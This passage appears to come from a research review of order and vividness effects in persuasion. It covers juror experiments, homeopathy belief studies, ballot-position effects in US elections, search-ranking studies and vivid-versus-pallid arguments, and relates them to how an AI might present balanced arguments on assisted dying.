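S_0 is the reader's opinion at the start, and s(x_1, …, x_k) is the strength she sees in all k arguments together. The equation by itself doesn't give extra weight to the beginning or the end of the text. If she weights +0.6 and −0.6 equally, they average to zero and she stays at 0.5. If she gives 60% of the weight to whichever argument she read first, she ends at 0.56 when the +0.6 argument comes first (an average of +0.12) and at 0.44 when the −0.6 argument does (an average of −0.12). With these invented weights, the difference of 0.12 between the two final opinions would be a primacy effect.

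Hogarth and Einhorn made different predictions for different tasks. For evidence that points both ways, they are:

| Task | Reader judges after each item | Reader judges only at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Short and simple | Recency | Primacy |
| Short and complex | Recency | Recency |
| Long | Tendency toward primacy | Tendency toward primacy |

In long series, they expected later items to count for less, because people would become less sensitive to new evidence as it accumulated. Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, explain why the model predicts recency in complex tasks. Combining many items in a single judgment takes a lot of memory and effort, so people update as they go, even if nobody has asked them to, and show the same recency as people who report an opinion at every step.

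An answer with six arguments counts as short, since Qiao and Lagnado classify a case with eight pieces of evidence that way. It is less clear whether it counts as simple. A task is simple when each piece of evidence is a single item and the reader is reasonably familiar with the task, and complex when it involves a lot of information or unfamiliar material. Six one-sentence arguments about assisted dying would probably be simple for most adults, while six paragraphs on prognosis and palliative sedation might not be. For readers who judge only at the end, the model predicts primacy for the one-sentence arguments and recency for the paragraphs.

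Other psychologists have predicted nearly the opposite. According to Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006), Hastie and Park argued in 1986 that judgments tend toward primacy when people form them as the information arrives, and toward recency when people construct them later from memory. Forming an impression silently may differ from reporting a number after each item, but we can't rely on both theories to predict what an ordinary reader will do.

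### Fact-finders who judge piece by piece

Qiao and Lagnado compared the two ways of judging in the same criminal case, loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British woman whose conviction for killing her two baby sons was overturned on appeal. In their first study, 159 people read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence, with either side's evidence first.

One group estimated the probability of guilt after every piece of evidence. Their final estimates averaged 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence came last, and the order also affected their verdicts. The other group read each side's four pieces together and gave an estimate after each set. The order made no detectable difference to this group's final estimates or verdicts.

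This supports the model's prediction for people who judge step by step. It counts against the prediction that complex tasks produce recency effects even when people judge the evidence as a whole. However, Qiao and Lagnado concede that their case may have been too easy to force anyone to update piece by piece.

In a second study, 93 people judged the first side piece by piece and the second side as a whole. Their judgements averaged 60.7% when the prosecution came last and 55.4% when the defence did, but the difference was not significant. Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency requires people to process the last side step by step. The sample was too small to settle this, because the 95% confidence interval around the 5.3-point difference runs from about 4 points of primacy to 15 points of recency.

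The people who judged whole sets also gave an interim judgment after the first side, but this produced no detectable order effect. If this result holds more widely, asking readers for their view between the two halves of an answer on assisted dying should do little to create an order effect unless they also judge each argument in the second half as they read it, though the homeopathy experiments of 2026 suggest otherwise.

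### The homeopathy experiments

The three experiments in *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* involved 1,124 people in Germany who believed that homeopathy works better than a placebo. Participants read two short texts. One described individual studies that had found homeopathy effective, and the other explained that the evidence as a whole shows it is no better than a placebo. They then chose one of three statements: homeopathy works beyond the placebo effect, it doesn't, or they had no idea.

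In the first two experiments, with 286 and 322 participants, one group read the supportive studies first, another read the scientific consensus first, and a control group read neither. After each text, readers rated how trustworthy they found the science on homeopathy. The third experiment, with 516 participants, repeated both orders with these ratings and added both orders without the rating between texts. A fifth group read only the consensus.

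The table shows how the final answers changed when the supportive studies came first and the consensus last, compared with the reverse order:

| Experiment | Question between the texts | Said homeopathy works | Said it doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | 22 points lower | 16 points higher |
| Second | Yes | No significant difference | 15 points higher |
| Third | Yes | 15 points lower | 18 points higher |
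| Third | No | No significant difference | 3 points lower, not significant |

People moved toward whatever they had read last, but only if they had answered a question in between. The researchers preregistered their prediction for the third experiment, and the effect replicated.

The comparison with and without the question is weaker evidence because the researchers had not planned it in advance. The order effect on the share who stopped believing differed by about 20 percentage points between the two situations, with a standard error of 8, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But each group had only about 100 people, so an order effect of 10 points without the question could easily have gone undetected.

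The belief-adjustment model can explain this result. A question between the texts makes people stop and form an opinion, so they process the material step by step. Believers who have just read supportive studies are more convinced, so reading the consensus next can reduce their belief by more. Without the question, readers may make one judgment at the end. The model predicts primacy in that case for a short, simple task, but the experiment found no clear effect in either direction.

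The researchers instead think the effect comes from a wish to be consistent. Participants rated the trustworthiness of the science, not homeopathy itself. In the third experiment, people who had just read the supportive studies rated the science at 5.6 out of 7, while those who had just read the consensus gave it 5.0. A believer who has just called the science trustworthy finds it awkward to dismiss it a minute later when it concludes that homeopathy doesn't work. A believer who reads the consensus first can call the science untrustworthy straight away and keep the belief.

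The later ratings are compatible with this. Among people who read the supportive studies first and then answered the question, those who gave up their belief mostly kept their trust in the science, while those who kept their belief lowered their trust. Either response removes the contradiction. The belief-adjustment model doesn't predict this pattern because it represents a reader by one number, with no separate variable for trust in a source.

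The researchers could have separated the two explanations by changing the middle question to whether homeopathy works. Step-by-step processing should still produce recency, since people would again form an opinion halfway through. But a wish to be consistent should now make them keep that first opinion, producing primacy. Older evidence suggests that commitment can have this effect. Hovland's participants resisted the second side after writing down their opinion for publication. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* also describes a study in which students acting as jurors gave a tentative verdict that later affected their final one.

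The consistency explanation could also account for the difference from Qiao and Lagnado's result. Their participants judged guilt halfway through, not the honesty of a source that was about to contradict itself, so they had no earlier statement of trust to stay consistent with when they saw the second side's evidence. But the two projects differed in many other ways, including the subject and whether participants already had a firm belief.

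The experiments also did not closely resemble reading a balanced answer. The supportive text always described isolated studies and the challenging text always described the consensus, so the two sides differed in strength of evidence as well as direction. Every participant started on the same side, and the researchers could not tell whether people had changed their minds or only their answers. Still, the results suggest that what readers do between the two halves can matter more than which half comes first. Someone discussing assisted dying with an AI may state an opinion halfway through without being asked.

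### Readers who follow Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule makes order irrelevant as long as the arguments and their meaning stay fixed. In the worked example, the argument for legalization multiplies the woman's odds by 4, so an equally strong argument against should bring her back to 0.5. In the belief-adjustment model, that argument instead takes her from 0.8 to 0.32, dividing her odds by 8.5. She overreacts to the second argument because it contradicts what she has just come to believe.

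People can also show recency without any contrast effect, simply by giving too little weight to what they already believe. *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating* models this with two weights, ω₁ for the previous belief and ω₂ for the new evidence. In terms of the logarithm of the odds,

new belief = ω₁ × previous belief + ω₂ × new evidence.

A Bayesian has both weights at 1. If only ω₂ differs from 1, the person reacts too much or too little to every argument, but the order still makes no difference. If ω₁ is below 1, each new argument reduces the influence of all earlier ones. With ω₁ at 0.8 and ω₂ at 1, the woman ends at 0.43 when the argument against comes last and at 0.57 when the argument in favour does. Unlike the simple contrast rule, this explanation also predicts recency for two unequal arguments on the same side, as Tubbs and colleagues found.

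All of these models assume that the reader's current belief contains everything that matters from earlier in the sequence. If so, someone at 70% should respond to a new signal in the same way however they got there. Sarnoff tested this by having the same participants update from a series of signals and do separate one-shot tasks, in which they received a starting probability and one new signal. Contrary to the assumption, beliefs built up signal by signal became as much as 15 percentage points more extreme than beliefs in the matching one-shot tasks.

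Participants who were sensitive to order overreacted when the last of the four signals contradicted the others, and their belief ended up 12 points lower than in the matching one-shot task. The belief-adjustment equation can't represent this reaction to a break in the run, because its only record of earlier signals is the latest belief. Most participants showed almost no order effect even though they reported a belief after every signal, so step-by-step judgment doesn't guarantee recency.

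A Bayesian can show order effects if being questioned is informative. *Order Effects in Bayesian Updates* treats each question as a small experiment in which respondents examine their own beliefs. If they think two questions are related, answering one affects their answer to the other. This could be a third explanation for the homeopathy results. A believer who is asked whether the science is trustworthy has to think about how much the belief depends on that science, which they may not have done otherwise.

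Horne and Livengood (2017), in *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism*, doubt that sensitivity to order shows people are irrational. They argue that the principle behind this charge can be read in two ways. On the first reading, people clearly violate the principle, but it is false. On the second, the evidence that people violate it is weak, and the principle would also discredit memory and perception, which depend on order too. Even if Horne and Livengood are right, it is still a practical problem that the same arguments can lead readers to different views.

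### When early arguments colour later ones

The models so far assume that an argument has a set strength, which the reader combines with a belief. Coherence accounts assume that people try to make everything they have read fit together. A woman who reads the argument from suffering first may then take "doctors sometimes get a prognosis wrong" as a reason for a second opinion. If she had started with the arguments against, she might have taken the same sentence to mean that some patients would die for nothing.

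Whether this gives the first side an advantage depends on when the reader settles on an interpretation. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* lists selective attention and tunnel vision among the ways early information can affect how people perceive and evaluate what follows. Readers who settle early should therefore show primacy.

Readers who wait until the end to judge may show no order effect. According to Pennington and Hastie's story model of jurors' decisions, people build a causal narrative from the evidence and judge by how coherent it is. Qiao and Lagnado think their participants may have done this when they judged whole sets of evidence. The arrangement of evidence still affected jurors in Pennington and Hastie's experiments, because a story was easier to build when the evidence followed the order of events than when it was grouped by legal issue. An argument about assisted dying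 has no obvious sequence of events, so the story model fits it less well than it fits a homicide case.

Wang and colleagues tried to combine coherence with step-by-step learning in UEcho, a computer model of a network in which compatible beliefs strengthen one another and incompatible ones weaken one another until the network settles. Beliefs based on more experience are harder to change. They used this to explain why practice removed recency among the students judging aircraft, but it does not easily explain the later experiments in which practice did not help.

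Qiao and Lagnado's data suggest that order can change how strong a piece of evidence seems. They asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, then calculated the predictions of Bayes' rule from the answers. People who judged piece by piece stayed close to these predictions at every stage, yet they showed a recency effect of 19 points.

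Participants' estimates could fit Bayes' rule at each step and still depend on the order of the evidence, because each prediction started from the participant's own previous estimate and used their own rating of the new evidence. The defence evidence may have looked stronger to people who had just read the prosecution's case. Errors too small to detect at any single step could also have added up to the same result. If order does affect how strong each argument seems, an AI could not make the order harmless just by choosing six arguments of equal strength.

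## Position in a list: ballots and search results

Most of the experiments so far asked at most a few hundred people for a rating or a mock verdict. Elections provide evidence from millions of real decisions, because every ballot must list its candidates in some order. Where officials choose the order, it can reflect how strong the candidates already are. If officials list incumbents first, for instance, the first candidate will often win, but might have won from any position. Some places assign positions by lot, so researchers get random assignment without running an experiment.

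### California's alphabet lottery

Until 1975, California listed incumbents first on the ballot in most statewide elections. The state's Supreme Court then struck down this rule and also rejected alphabetical order, which favours the same surnames every time. The legislature introduced a lottery instead. Before each election, officials draw the 26 letters at random and use the resulting order as the alphabet for that election, so Campbell appears above Carlson if M was drawn before R. The draw takes place after the deadline for entering the race, so nobody can decide whether to run based on their ballot position.

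In local elections, every voter in a race sees the candidates in the order drawn. In statewide races, that order applies only in the first of 80 districts. In each later district, the top name moves to the bottom, so every candidate is listed first in at least one district.

Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, studied 473 candidates in statewide races from 1978 to 2002. They compared each candidate's vote share in districts where the candidate was listed first with the share in other districts. In general elections, being listed first made no detectable difference to Democrats (a gain of 0.05 percentage points) or Republicans (a loss of 0.06). Minor-party candidates typically gained 0.2 to 0.6 points, which is large relative to their small vote shares. In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, Democrats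 gained 1.9 points and Republicans 2.2.

These gains can be read as the share of voters who simply choose the first name. Suppose that a fraction λ of voters always do so, while the rest ignore the order and give a candidate the share s. The candidate then receives λ + (1 − λ)s in first place and (1 − λ)s in any other. The difference is λ, however popular the candidate is. A gain of 2 points would therefore occur if 2 voters in 100 chose the first name and the order did not affect the other 98.

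A small gain in votes can decide who wins. Meredith and Salant (2013) counted the winners from each ballot position in 7,846 Californian elections for city councils and for school and community college boards. Candidates listed first won 55.1% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if order didn't matter. The difference is about one in ten of the races they would otherwise have lost. Even when only two candidates competed for one seat, the one listed first won 53.1% of the time.

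Two later studies used larger collections of Californian local elections, which have no party labels. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) found that being listed first added 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points to a candidate's vote share across 29,076 elections. *Rational Inattention and the Size of Government* (Firoozi and Carney, 2025) found a gain of 1.5 points across about 23,000. Both found little or no effect in races for mayor. Firoozi and Carney found gains of up to 4 points for public finance officers and school superintendents, whom few voters know much about.

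Freeder and colleagues also found that the gain depended on the candidate. Among candidates who did not already hold the office, first place added 1.9 points for non-white candidates and 1.2 for white ones. In elections on the same day as a presidential election, it added 3.4 points for non-white women and 0.6 for white women. Freeder and colleagues think first place helps most when voters would otherwise overlook a candidate. But the difference between white and non-white candidates was largest in the most Republican counties, so first place may also offset some voters' reluctance to choose a non-white candidate. The election results can't distinguish these explanations because they don't record people's reasons for voting.

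### Other states

Texas draws the order of candidates on the ballot separately in each county. Grant (2017), in *The ballot order effect is huge*, analysed the state's 2014 primaries and runoffs. In races that voters knew little about, such as those for judges, moving from last to first on the ballot raised a candidate's vote share by nearly ten percentage points. The effect was much smaller in a few well-publicized races.

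New Hampshire is a harder test, because its voters are unusually engaged and its general-election ballots put each party in its own column. *Candidate name order effects in New Hampshire* (MacInnis, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reports 84 tests, one for each candidate in each race. In primaries, 90% of candidates did better when listed first than when listed elsewhere, compared with 67% in general elections. In the 2016 presidential election, being listed first gained Donald Trump 1.7 points and Hillary Clinton 1.5. Political campaign committees had paid two of the authors, and one of those committees was a co-author's. An expert report based on the primaries had also helped to persuade the state's Supreme Court to require name rotation.

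| Elections | Gain in vote share from first place | Source |
|---|---|---|
| California, statewide general elections, major parties | None detected | Ho and Imai |
| California, statewide primaries, major parties | About 2 points | Ho and Imai |
| California, local elections | 1.3 to 1.5 points | Freeder and colleagues |
| California, finance officers and school superintendents | Up to 4 points | Firoozi and Carney |
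| Texas, little-known races in primaries | Nearly 10 points, compared with last place | Grant |
| New Hampshire, president, 2016 | About 1.6 points | MacInnis and colleagues |

MacInnis and colleagues conclude from the last row that if first place was worth as much in Michigan, Wisconsin and Florida as in New Hampshire, rotating the names would have given all three states, and the presidency, to Clinton. Trump's name came first on every ballot in these states, and he won them by 0.2, 0.8 and 1.2 points. However, their significance test implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.2 to 3 points around the New Hampshire estimate. If the effect was at the lower end, rotation would probably not have changed the result in any of the three states.

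### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the variation depends on what voters know. A party label gives someone who has never heard of a candidate a reason to choose, and the label is the same wherever the candidate is listed. Voters don't have this help in primaries and nonpartisan elections. Firoozi and Carney used Google searches for each office to measure public interest. They estimated a gain of 2.3 points for the least-searched offices and essentially none for the most-searched.

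Evidence from turnout supports this explanation more weakly. If uninformed voters drive the effect, it should be larger when a presidential election brings more of them to the polls. Freeder and colleagues found a larger gain at presidential elections than at local elections held separately (1.5 points versus 1.1), but the difference could be due to chance. Meredith and Salant also found no significant difference in the effect between local races held alongside statewide general elections and those held separately.

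Meredith and Salant found that candidates listed first gained an average of 1.5 points in races with three or four candidates and 3.4 points in races with five to nine. Combining races of different sizes, however, can make the gain look larger than it is. If order made no difference, and we combined a race between two equal candidates with a race between ten, the two first-placed candidates would average 30% of the vote (50% and 10%). The other ten would average 14%, because nine of them come from the larger race. Being listed first would therefore appear to add 16 points. Freeder and colleagues' simplest calculation gave a gain of about 10 points, most of which disappeared once they compared races with the same number of candidates.

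Rotating the ballot order can also distort estimates of its effect. According to MIT Election Lab's *Ballot order effects*, Krosnick, Miller and Tichy found in 2003 that George W. Bush's share of the vote in California in 2000 was almost 10 points higher where he was listed first than where he was listed last. But California draws one order for the whole state and then rotates it through districts numbered from north to south. With seven candidates, Bush was listed first in every seventh district. Ho and Imai showed that these districts had more registered Republicans than those where he was listed last. When they compared first position with all the other positions, the gain fell to about 1 point and was no longer statistically significant.

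They also point out that testing many candidates produces false findings. If a researcher tests seven candidates and accepts a 10% risk of a false finding each time, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, assuming the tests are independent.

Other researchers have questioned Ho and Imai's result. Pasek, Schneider and colleagues (2014), in *Prevalence and Moderators of the Candidate Name-Order Effect*, studied 402 candidates in Californian general elections and found a small advantage for first place whichever method they used. MacInnis and colleagues, one of whom also worked on that study, say that Ho and Imai's data contained many entry errors and that the pair's analysis did not adjust for party registration. By contrast, Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, found little systematic evidence of an order effect in California's 1998 general election.

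The remaining disagreement is smaller than it looks, and is mainly about whether well-known candidates gain nothing or about a point. The later analysis of California put Bush's gain in 2000 at 1.7 points, down from an earlier estimate of almost 10, and Krosnick was an author of both. Ho and Imai's average for Democrats has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.9 to 0.9 points, which rules out an average gain of 2 points in general elections but not a gain of half a point. For Democratic presidential candidates alone, they estimate a gain of 1.1 points with a standard error of 1.0, which is compatible with the New Hampshire result.

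### Why the first name gains

The most common explanation is satisficing, which means taking the first acceptable option instead of comparing all of them. In Ho and Imai's version, reading about each further candidate takes effort, and a voter stops when the likely benefit no longer seems worth that effort. This explains why the effect grows with longer lists and shrinks when voters already know the candidates.

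California ballots print each candidate's occupation. Firoozi and Carney found that in races without an incumbent, being listed first helped candidates with relevant experience, such as teachers running for a school board, two to four times as much as it helped other candidates. Voters may be going down the list until they find somebody who looks qualified.

Meredith and Salant found evidence against the simplest satisficing explanation. When a race fills three seats, each voter can choose up to three candidates. A satisficing voter who accepts the first name still has two votes left, so the second candidate should do as well as the first. But in races with several winners, candidates listed first won 6.9 percentage points more often than those listed second. Some voters may not have realized that they could choose more than one candidate, but Meredith and Salant found that this couldn't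 fully explain the difference.

Voters may instead think harder about the first name. MacInnis and colleagues suggest that people usually look for reasons to support a candidate and think of fewer as they tire, which would favour the top of the list. But if voters can think only of reasons against the candidates, they will think of the most objections to the first, and the last may benefit. Firoozi and Carney found an advantage for last place, about half as large as the advantage for first, in lists of five or more candidates but not in lists of three or four.

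Some votes are mistakes. Shue and Luttmer (2009), in *Who Misvotes?*, studied California's 2003 recall election, whose ballot had 135 candidates. Minor candidates' vote shares almost doubled when their names were next to a major candidate's, presumably because some voters marked the wrong line. Such mistakes don't explain an advantage for first place, because the first name has only one neighbour to take stray votes from, while most names have two.

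Voters could also treat first place as an endorsement. That would be reasonable where the law puts incumbents or the largest party first. California uses a lottery, so the order means nothing there, but voters who don't know this might still think it means something. Igou and Bless's experiments give this explanation some support, since order stopped mattering when participants had reason to think it meant nothing. The election results can't be used to test the explanation, because they don't record what voters believed about the order.

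None of these explanations fits the 2016 presidential election very well, since nearly everyone knew the candidates and the ballot named their parties. MacInnis and colleagues suggest ambivalence, meaning that a voter who knows many reasons for and against each candidate may be so evenly divided that a trivial difference decides their vote. This explanation is the most relevant to balanced answers, because a reader who has just seen good arguments on both sides of assisted dying could be similarly divided. But it remains a guess, because they did not measure ambivalence among New Hampshire's voters.

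In an experiment reported in *Moderators of Candidate Name-Order Effects in Elections* (Kim, Krosnick and Casasanto, 2015), participants in a national survey read two invented candidates' positions on issues and then voted for one. The order of the names still affected the vote, more strongly for participants with less information. Reading about the options may therefore weaken the advantage of being listed first without removing it.

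### Voting on a policy

Some ballots ask voters to approve or reject proposed laws. In 2012, allies of California's governor Jerry Brown changed the elections code so that his tax proposal would appear first among 11 propositions. Many people assumed this would help it pass. *Ballot order effects in direct democracy elections* (Matsusaka, 2016) tested whether being listed first gives a proposition an advantage.

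In California, propositions get about half a percentage point more support for each position nearer the top of the ballot. But until 2012 the legislature's proposals were listed before those from citizens, and between 1958 and 2014 voters approved 72% of the legislature's proposals and only 37% of the citizens'. Texas gives better evidence because it has assigned the order of its propositions by lot since 1986. Across 240 Texas propositions, approval fell by 0.03 points with each step down the ballot, which is indistinguishable from zero. When Matsusaka compared only propositions on the same ballot, approval rose by 0.20 points per step down, which was also not significant.

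He used opinion polls to study California, since pollsters asked about only some of the propositions and often in a different order. For 242 propositions, he compared support in the last poll with support in the election. The gap changed by −0.07 points per position, and his data are compatible with anything from −0.31 to 0.17. Moving a proposition ten places down could therefore lower its support by up to about 3 points, but there is no good evidence that it lowers support at all.

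Satisficing may explain the difference from candidate elections. A voter who chooses the first candidate for mayor can stop without considering the others, but a voter who votes yes on Proposition 1 still has to judge Proposition 2. A tired voter might skip Proposition 2 or vote no, but has no reason to favor whichever proposition came first.

Matsusaka studied the position of whole questions, such as whether assisted dying appears as Proposition 1 or Proposition 7. He found that an item can come first in a list without gaining support when it isn't competing with the others for a single vote. He did not vary whether voters read the case for a proposition or the case against it first, so his result doesn't show that order is irrelevant when people judge policies.

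### Search results with both sides

Search results are also a list, but each entry links to text that people can read before they decide. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME)* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 undecided voters in the United States and India. The American participants chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the two main candidates in Australia's 2010 election, and most knew little about either. The participants used a mock search engine that returned 30 results.

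All participants could open the same pages. One group saw the pages favouring Gillard at the top and those favouring Abbott at the bottom, another saw the reverse, and a third saw a mixture. Participants' preferences shifted toward the candidate whose pages ranked higher. Epstein and Robertson concluded that biased rankings could shift undecided voters' preferences by 20% or more. Few participants noticed the bias when a page favouring the other candidate also appeared near the top.

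The 20% is a relative increase in the number of people supporting the favoured candidate. If 50 participants in 100 supported Gillard before searching and 60 did afterwards, that is a 20% increase, although only 10 in 100 changed sides. The effect is still far larger than the gain from first place on most ballots. The American participants had no party loyalty in an Australian election and little other information, so the effect is probably near the upper end of what rankings can produce.

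They also don't show that order itself caused the shift. People open the top results most often and spend the most time on them. Someone who opens five pages from the top of the Gillard-first ranking may read five in her favour and none in Abbott's, which is effectively a one-sided text even though the full list was balanced.

Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) tried to separate these two causes in *This Is Not What We Ordered*. They preregistered their predictions and analysis. Participants with mild opinions on one of five debated topics saw search results that gave both sides equal space overall, in rankings that favoured one side to different degrees. The ranking had no detectable effect on how much their attitudes changed.

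In an unplanned analysis, participants tended to move toward the view that most of the results they examined supported. This suggests that people respond to how much they read on each side, not to which side ranks higher. But participants chose what to examine, so some may have picked results that matched a view they were already moving toward. An experiment that assigned people a fixed amount to read from each side, in different orders, would be more convincing and much closer to a test of a balanced answer.

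Some search engines put a short extract that answers the question above the ordinary results. Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, tested these extracts in a preregistered study of 182 people. Participants without strong opinions on topics such as school uniforms tended to adopt the extract's position and repeat its reasons. However, the extract differs from an ordinary result in more than its rank. It stands out on the page, seems to answer the question directly and gives only one side.

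### From lists to arguments

How far these findings apply to an AI's answers depends on what the user asks. Suppose someone asks which country's assisted-dying law would be the best model, and the AI lists eight. The user has to pick one, probably knows little about most of them and may stop at the first that seems reasonable. Ballots show the largest order effects under these conditions, so the country listed first could gain a real advantage. If the user asks about only two countries and already knows both laws well, the advantage should be much smaller.

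An answer with three arguments for legalization and three against differs from a ballot because the reader doesn't have to choose just one argument and can remain undecided. Many readers also already have an opinion, which can guide them as a party label guides a voter. We therefore can't use the ballot figures to estimate how much support legalization would gain if the case for it went first. But unlike separate propositions, the two sides compete for a single judgment, so Matsusaka's result for separate propositions doesn't show that the gain would be zero.

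The search experiments are most relevant to readers who don't finish. Suppose 10% of readers stop after the first side, and reading only that side moves them 10 points toward it. Their support for legalization will be 20 points higher when the case for it comes first than when the case against it does. The average across all readers will then differ by 2 points, even if order doesn't affect anyone who reads the whole answer.

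## Vivid examples and salient arguments

In 1980 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued that vivid information influences people's judgments more than dull information does. By their definition, vivid information holds our attention and excites the imagination to the extent that it is emotionally interesting, concrete enough to call up images, and close to us in time, in space or to the senses (quoted in Blondé and Girandola, 2016, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*). Researchers call information without these qualities pallid.

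An argument's salience depends on what surrounds it. If an answer on assisted dying tells a patient's story for each of its six arguments, all six are vivid but none stands out. If five arguments come with stories and the sixth gives only a percentage, readers may notice the percentage most.

### A patient on one side and a percentage on the other

Suppose an AI makes the argument from suffering by writing, "Ruth, 68, can no longer swallow. Her daughter wets her lips with a sponge every twenty minutes." It makes the argument from mistaken prognoses by writing, "In 20 cases out of 100, patients outlive a forecast of death within six months." Both passages are relevant and about the same length, but Ruth's story has all the qualities in Nisbett and Ross's definition of vividness, while the statistic has almost none.

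The AI could just as easily have done the reverse. It could have made the case against with the story of Tom, whose doctors gave him five months to live in 2019 and who danced at his daughter's wedding last week, and the case for with the percentage of dying patients whose pain does not respond to treatment.

These versions also give readers different information. Readers learn what this kind of dying is like only from Ruth's story, and how common it is only from a percentage. Someone who becomes more favourable to legalization after reading about Ruth may have learned something relevant. To isolate vividness, an experimenter has to change how vividly the text describes the facts without changing the facts themselves, which is harder than swapping the order of two paragraphs.

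### A mock trial with one vivid side

Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980) tested the effect of vividness when readers see both sides. publicdefenders.us' *Holy Guacamole, That Was Persuasive!* describes the experiment. Participants read arguments from a drunk-driving trial. Half read vivid arguments for the defence and pallid ones for the prosecution, and the other half read the reverse. In the pallid version of one prosecution argument, the defendant knocked over a bowl as he left a party. In the vivid version, the bowl held guacamole, which splattered across a white shag rug.

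Participants listed the arguments, weighted them and rated how likely the man was to be guilty, both immediately after reading and 48 hours later. Vividness had no immediate effect on their judgments, but after two days they were more likely to acquit if the defence's arguments had been the vivid ones.

Participants remembered about the same number of arguments in total after the delay, but more of these were vivid. For example, if each side makes six arguments and a juror later remembers six of the twelve, she might remember four from the vivid side and two from the other. This explanation relies on what Tversky and Kahneman called the availability heuristic, the tendency to judge by whatever comes to mind easily.

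Later evidence has made it less certain that vivid arguments persuade because they are easier to recall. In an experiment by Shedler and Manis (1986), photographs affected both which arguments people could recall and what they concluded. But Blondé and Girandola report that a statistical analysis suggested the effect on recall did not cause the effect on conclusions. In Miller and Campbell's study, too, what students remembered did not account for their opinions.

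The trial experiment was also small, with around 45 people, judging by one of its statistical tests. The two groups read opposite versions, so the difference between them is larger than the effect of making one side vivid. If vivid defence arguments lower the estimated chance of guilt by 5 points and vivid prosecution arguments raise it by 5, the groups will differ by 10.

If the delayed effect is real, a survey taken straight after reading could miss it. Participants had already judged the man's guilt on the first day and could have repeated that judgment two days later. Vividness made a difference only after the delay, which suggests that they formed their opinion again from what they still remembered. A voter who reads the answer on assisted dying a week before a referendum may do the same, and may remember Ruth but not the percentage.

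### Competition for attention

Taylor and Thompson reviewed the laboratory experiments in 1982 and concluded that the vividness effect was "weak if existent at all". They attributed the mixed results mainly to the many imprecise ways researchers had varied vividness. Some had compared a video with a printed text, for example, which differ in much more than vividness.

Taylor and Thompson also proposed that vividness has an effect only when other things compete for a person's attention. This is usually the case outside the laboratory, where people may notice a vivid message but overlook a pallid one. In most experiments, participants were given one message and knew they were supposed to attend to it, so the vivid version had no advantage.

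Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, tested this proposal with recorded messages on two social issues. Some participants were told to pay attention, while others heard the message seemingly by accident and could attend to whatever they liked. Vividness made no difference in the first group, but in the second the vivid message was less memorable and less persuasive than the pallid one, the opposite of what the proposal predicts. The effect, which Blondé and Girandola put at *d* = −0.46, appeared again in a second experiment.

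Frey and Eagly concluded that the colourful language and metaphors kept people from taking in the main point. One of their messages was that airlines should not publicize terrorist threats, because publicity would give the terrorists what they want. In the vivid version, the terrorists were "these foaming martyrs".

Someone who asks an AI about assisted dying has chosen to read about it, so a balanced answer as a whole may face little competition. But the arguments within it compete with one another, as they did in the mock trial. None of Frey and Eagly's participants heard a vivid case for one side next to a pallid case for the other, so their results don't rule out an advantage for the vivid side of a balanced answer. They do show that vivid writing can make an argument less persuasive.

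### Whether the detail fits the argument

Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, thought that the foaming martyrs evoked an image that worked against the message. Someone who imagines a fanatic willing to die on their flight probably wants to hear about the threat, and so disagrees with the message. They proposed that vivid detail helps a message when the image supports its argument and hinders it otherwise.

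In the first experiment, 45 students read a message about the dangers of smoking, drinking and gaining weight. The pallid version said that alcohol slows reactions and so makes accidents more likely. One vivid version described "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", an image that fits the argument. The other said that reactions slow "to a snail's pace", an image that has nothing to do with accidents. Students who read the fitting version later remembered an average of 6.5 arguments, compared with 4.2 for each of the other two versions.

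The second experiment, with 288 students, returned to terrorist threats. In the version with fitting images, the threats came from "a zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls. Smith and Shaffer also wrote each version with either strong arguments or weak ones, such as the worry that panicking passengers might be sick on the carpet. Students then rated the policy of keeping threats quiet on a scale from 1 to 9, with higher numbers for greater agreement with the message:

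| | Pallid | Vivid, images don't fit | Vivid, images fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments | 5.75 | 5.27 | 6.49 |
| Weak arguments | 3.67 | 4.08 | 3.90 |
| Difference | 2.08 | 1.19 | 2.59 |

The bottom row measures how closely students were reading, because someone who thinks about the arguments will respond differently to strong and weak ones. Students distinguished strong arguments from weak ones more when the images fitted than when they didn't. Across all students, neither vivid version clearly differed from the pallid one. The pattern came from students who, according to a questionnaire, don't particularly enjoy thinking hard. The others distinguished strong arguments from weak ones whatever the images.

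Fitting images raised agreement by 0.74 when the arguments were strong but only by 0.23 when they were weak. If these results apply to balanced answers, two equally vivid stories, one for each side of assisted dying, could have unequal effects, helping the side with the stronger arguments more. Some people would welcome that, since it means readers are responding to the quality of the arguments.

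A vivid image can also support the side it was meant to oppose. The image of Ruth's exhausted daughter with the sponge is meant to show how much Ruth is suffering, but it may remind a reader how easily a patient could come to feel like a burden, which is an argument against legalization. Kisielius and Sternthal's experiments in *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (1984) supported the more general idea that the effect of vividness depends on whether the information it brings to mind is favourable. Their *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (1986) used this idea to explain why vividness often has no effect, but sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. If vivid writing brings good and bad associations to mind in equal measure, they may cancel out.

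*Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* (2020) reports a further risk of stories about suffering: people think less of innocent victims when the suffering has more emotional impact. It also notes that a short written description in the third person is less vivid than a video. Two sentences about Ruth may therefore have smaller benefits and risks than a filmed interview.

### The average effect and what it leaves out

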